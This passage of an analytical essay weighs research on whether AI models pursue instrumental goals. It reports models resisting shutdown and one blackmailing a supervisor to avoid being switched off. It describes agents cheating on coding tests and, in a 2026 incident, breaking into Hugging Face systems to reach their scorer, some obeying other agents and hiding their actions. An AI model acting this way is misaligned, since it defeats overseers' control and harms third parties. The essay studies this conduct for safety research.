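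Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reported a similar experiment in July 2025. At first, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the shutdown immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the instructions warned it that a shutdown might come and that it should comply. It rose to 100% when they also said that complying took precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. The same wording worked every time on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. (These figures are not directly comparable with Schlatter's, because a model that looked around before complying counted as a failure.)

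They also told each model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Thorstad treats this as giving the models a reason for the request, but it also makes the test harder, since a model that wanted to survive would have more reason to resist. All three still complied every time, and did so again when the request came after they had submitted their answers, as in the last column of the table. This is good evidence against a strong wish to survive in these models, though a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

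The original experimenters don't dispute this. They say the models resisted largely to finish the task, and that they never claimed to have found a general wish to survive. But they point out that the clearest wording did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. They are also not surprised that some prompt removes the behaviour. They consider it harder to find a prompt that produces a behaviour, but expect that enough searching would find one for almost any behaviour. How hard the researchers had to look therefore matters, and they say they found the resistance on about their second attempt.

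It is less clear how reassuring the result is. The convergence argument does not require agents to value survival for its own sake. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish some maths problems is doing roughly what Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. If the goal comes from a prompt, a prompt can also limit it when the person writing it knows what to rule out. Maya could mention the shutdown because she had thought of it, but she might not think to tell the program not to cancel somebody else's booking.

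Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and he doesn't expect his opponents or allies to deny that, unless people intervene, some future ones will too. But he denies that this gives much support to the claim that they will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Schlatter's evidence comes from a single study with a harmless task. The resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, and there is some evidence that clearer instructions remove it.

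Grok 4 stood out only after the researchers had clarified the instructions, which weakens the point about one model. The harmlessness of the task matters more, because a model that cares about people has a strong reason to stop before a catastrophe but not during a maths test.

### When there is no task to finish

Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 read a fictional company's emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

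Lynch and colleagues also ran a version in which the models had no explicit goal and an email said that the replacement system would have the same priorities. If a model wanted to survive only as a means to its goal, a replacement with the same goal should have served that goal just as well. Most models still used blackmail. This looks more like the last row of the table, but only some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others doubted what the email said about the replacement, or argued that they had been good for the company.

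*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment and one other study of self-preservation, and finds that both give weak positive evidence. It points out that Lynch's scenario made a harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal. The models may therefore have treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve. Neither study looked for less obvious behaviour, such as acquiring resources or concealing abilities. This is a serious gap because an agent that planned ahead would have less need for last-minute blackmail.

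### Changing the wording of the goal

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, has 76 written scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, self-replication and deception. Another model judges whether each response shows the behaviour being tested. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to each scenario. The first was an instruction to put the model's objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the second was an instruction to be transparent, accept being overridden and not resist shutdown. Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, showed the behaviour in 81.69% of valid responses with the first ending and 2.82% with the second.

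This large difference doesn't show which kind of step the model took. The first ending comes close to asking for the behaviour, so a model could score highly just by following instructions. Hoscilowicz reports no scores without either ending, so we don't know which of the two made more difference. In the base version of the same model, which has had no training in following instructions, the rate fell much less, from 60.00% to 25.35%. This suggests much of the difference in the Instruct version came from following instructions.

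*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same scenarios to test OLMo-3-7B-Think at sixteen stages of its training. In the last part, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. We might expect this to raise the model's score if rewarding results teaches a model to pursue whatever helps to produce them. The score was 25.0% before an earlier stage of training on people's preferences. It reached 46.1% after 200 steps of reward training, then fell to 11.8% by the end.

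The peak is uncertain because a single scenario changes the score by 1.3 points, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at that stage, compared with 88% at the end. Statistical tests support the overall fall, although the abstract and the main text give different p-values for it. But the score may have fallen because the model became better at recognizing what people would object to, rather than less inclined to reason about means. The researchers also capped responses at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if training made the model's reasoning longer, more of its later responses may have ended before they reached a decision. Alparslan and colleagues say that a positive score does not show that the model has a corresponding goal.

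*SchemeArena* (2026) compares agents with and without an explicit long-term goal, and with and without pressure. Adding the goal sharply increased the rate of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of an objective. The rate reached 74% in o1, 76% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about 80% in two Qwen3 models, all of which are now old. *SchemeArena* calls the assigned goal "instrumental", but for the agent it is the end, and the covert behaviour is the means. The result shows that these agents often needed an assigned goal before they would scheme reliably. It doesn't show whether they would have stopped scheming if the prompt had said how far to pursue the goal.

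*ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Its coding tasks have tests that conflict with the written description, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with two of the prompts, but with another, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Their performance on the original, solvable tasks did not differ significantly between prompts, so the drop in cheating was not due to worse programming. GPT-5 may have assumed the user wanted it to pass the tests until a prompt told it otherwise. o3's remaining cheating is harder to explain this way.

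The wording of the prompt also mattered less on larger software tasks. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of these tasks under the main prompt, which the researchers had refined to discourage cheating, compared with 66% under a looser prompt. Either GPT-5 lost track of the instruction during a long task, or the goal of passing the tests influenced its actions more than the instruction did.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

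In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' apparent motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators reviewed the agents' actions and their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards a decision.

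Ambiguity explains much less here than in the maths test. The agents were clearly told how to solve each task and that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Many of the tasks were in fact impossible to solve in the intended way.

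METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer, the program they expected to mark their work, or access to it, and 89 as wanting to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or something similar. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60.

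This looks like means-end reasoning, and one of the agents' mistakes supports that reading. They had already found answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had found them, so they kept looking for a way around the check. If they had only wanted to submit a correct answer, they could have stopped.

Some agents, however, gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which can't have been a means to their own success. One of them reasoned, "We should obey collective." METR notes that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and that a researcher said training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. So they may have reasoned from a goal when they attacked the scorer, and from what they took to be an order when they sacrificed their own runs. Agents also often joined the attack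 with no clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something useful.

METR could not rerun the incident with different instructions, because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model involved. So we don't know whether plainly telling an agent to stop and report when a task is impossible would have prevented the attack.

### Why the written reasons don't settle it

It is hard to answer these questions from what the models wrote, because the same sentence can fit either kind of step. When Gemini failed to accept the shutdown, it would write that it needed to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. It might have written this because it wanted to finish, or because it thought the user wanted it to. In a third of these runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. When the instructions had warned it about the shutdown, it raised this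 possibility in 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply. In such runs, Gemini may have been trying to solve a puzzle rather than deciding whether to let anyone switch it off.

Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the choice. Maya could sincerely tell her father that she chose the trio for its unhurried interval, when she would have chosen whichever concert finished early. A model has learned from a great deal of writing in which people explain their actions, so it could write a plausible reason that played little part in its choice.

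METR's investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to interpret it. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they did not have time to check its classification of the 100 agents carefully.

The agents' written reasoning is still useful evidence. METR found that the agents tried to disguise their actions from the scorer but seemed to assume that it would not read their reasoning, where they wrote quite openly about cheating. So they probably did not invent an interest in the scorer to mislead a reader. This makes it likely that they considered the scorer, but not that each of them acted because of it.

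We could test whether an agent acts for the reason it gives by taking that reason away, as in the causal definition of intention. If an agent says it is attacking Hugging Face to learn how its task will be marked, experimenters could tell it exactly how the task will be marked. If it believed them and continued the attack, it would have to have some other reason.
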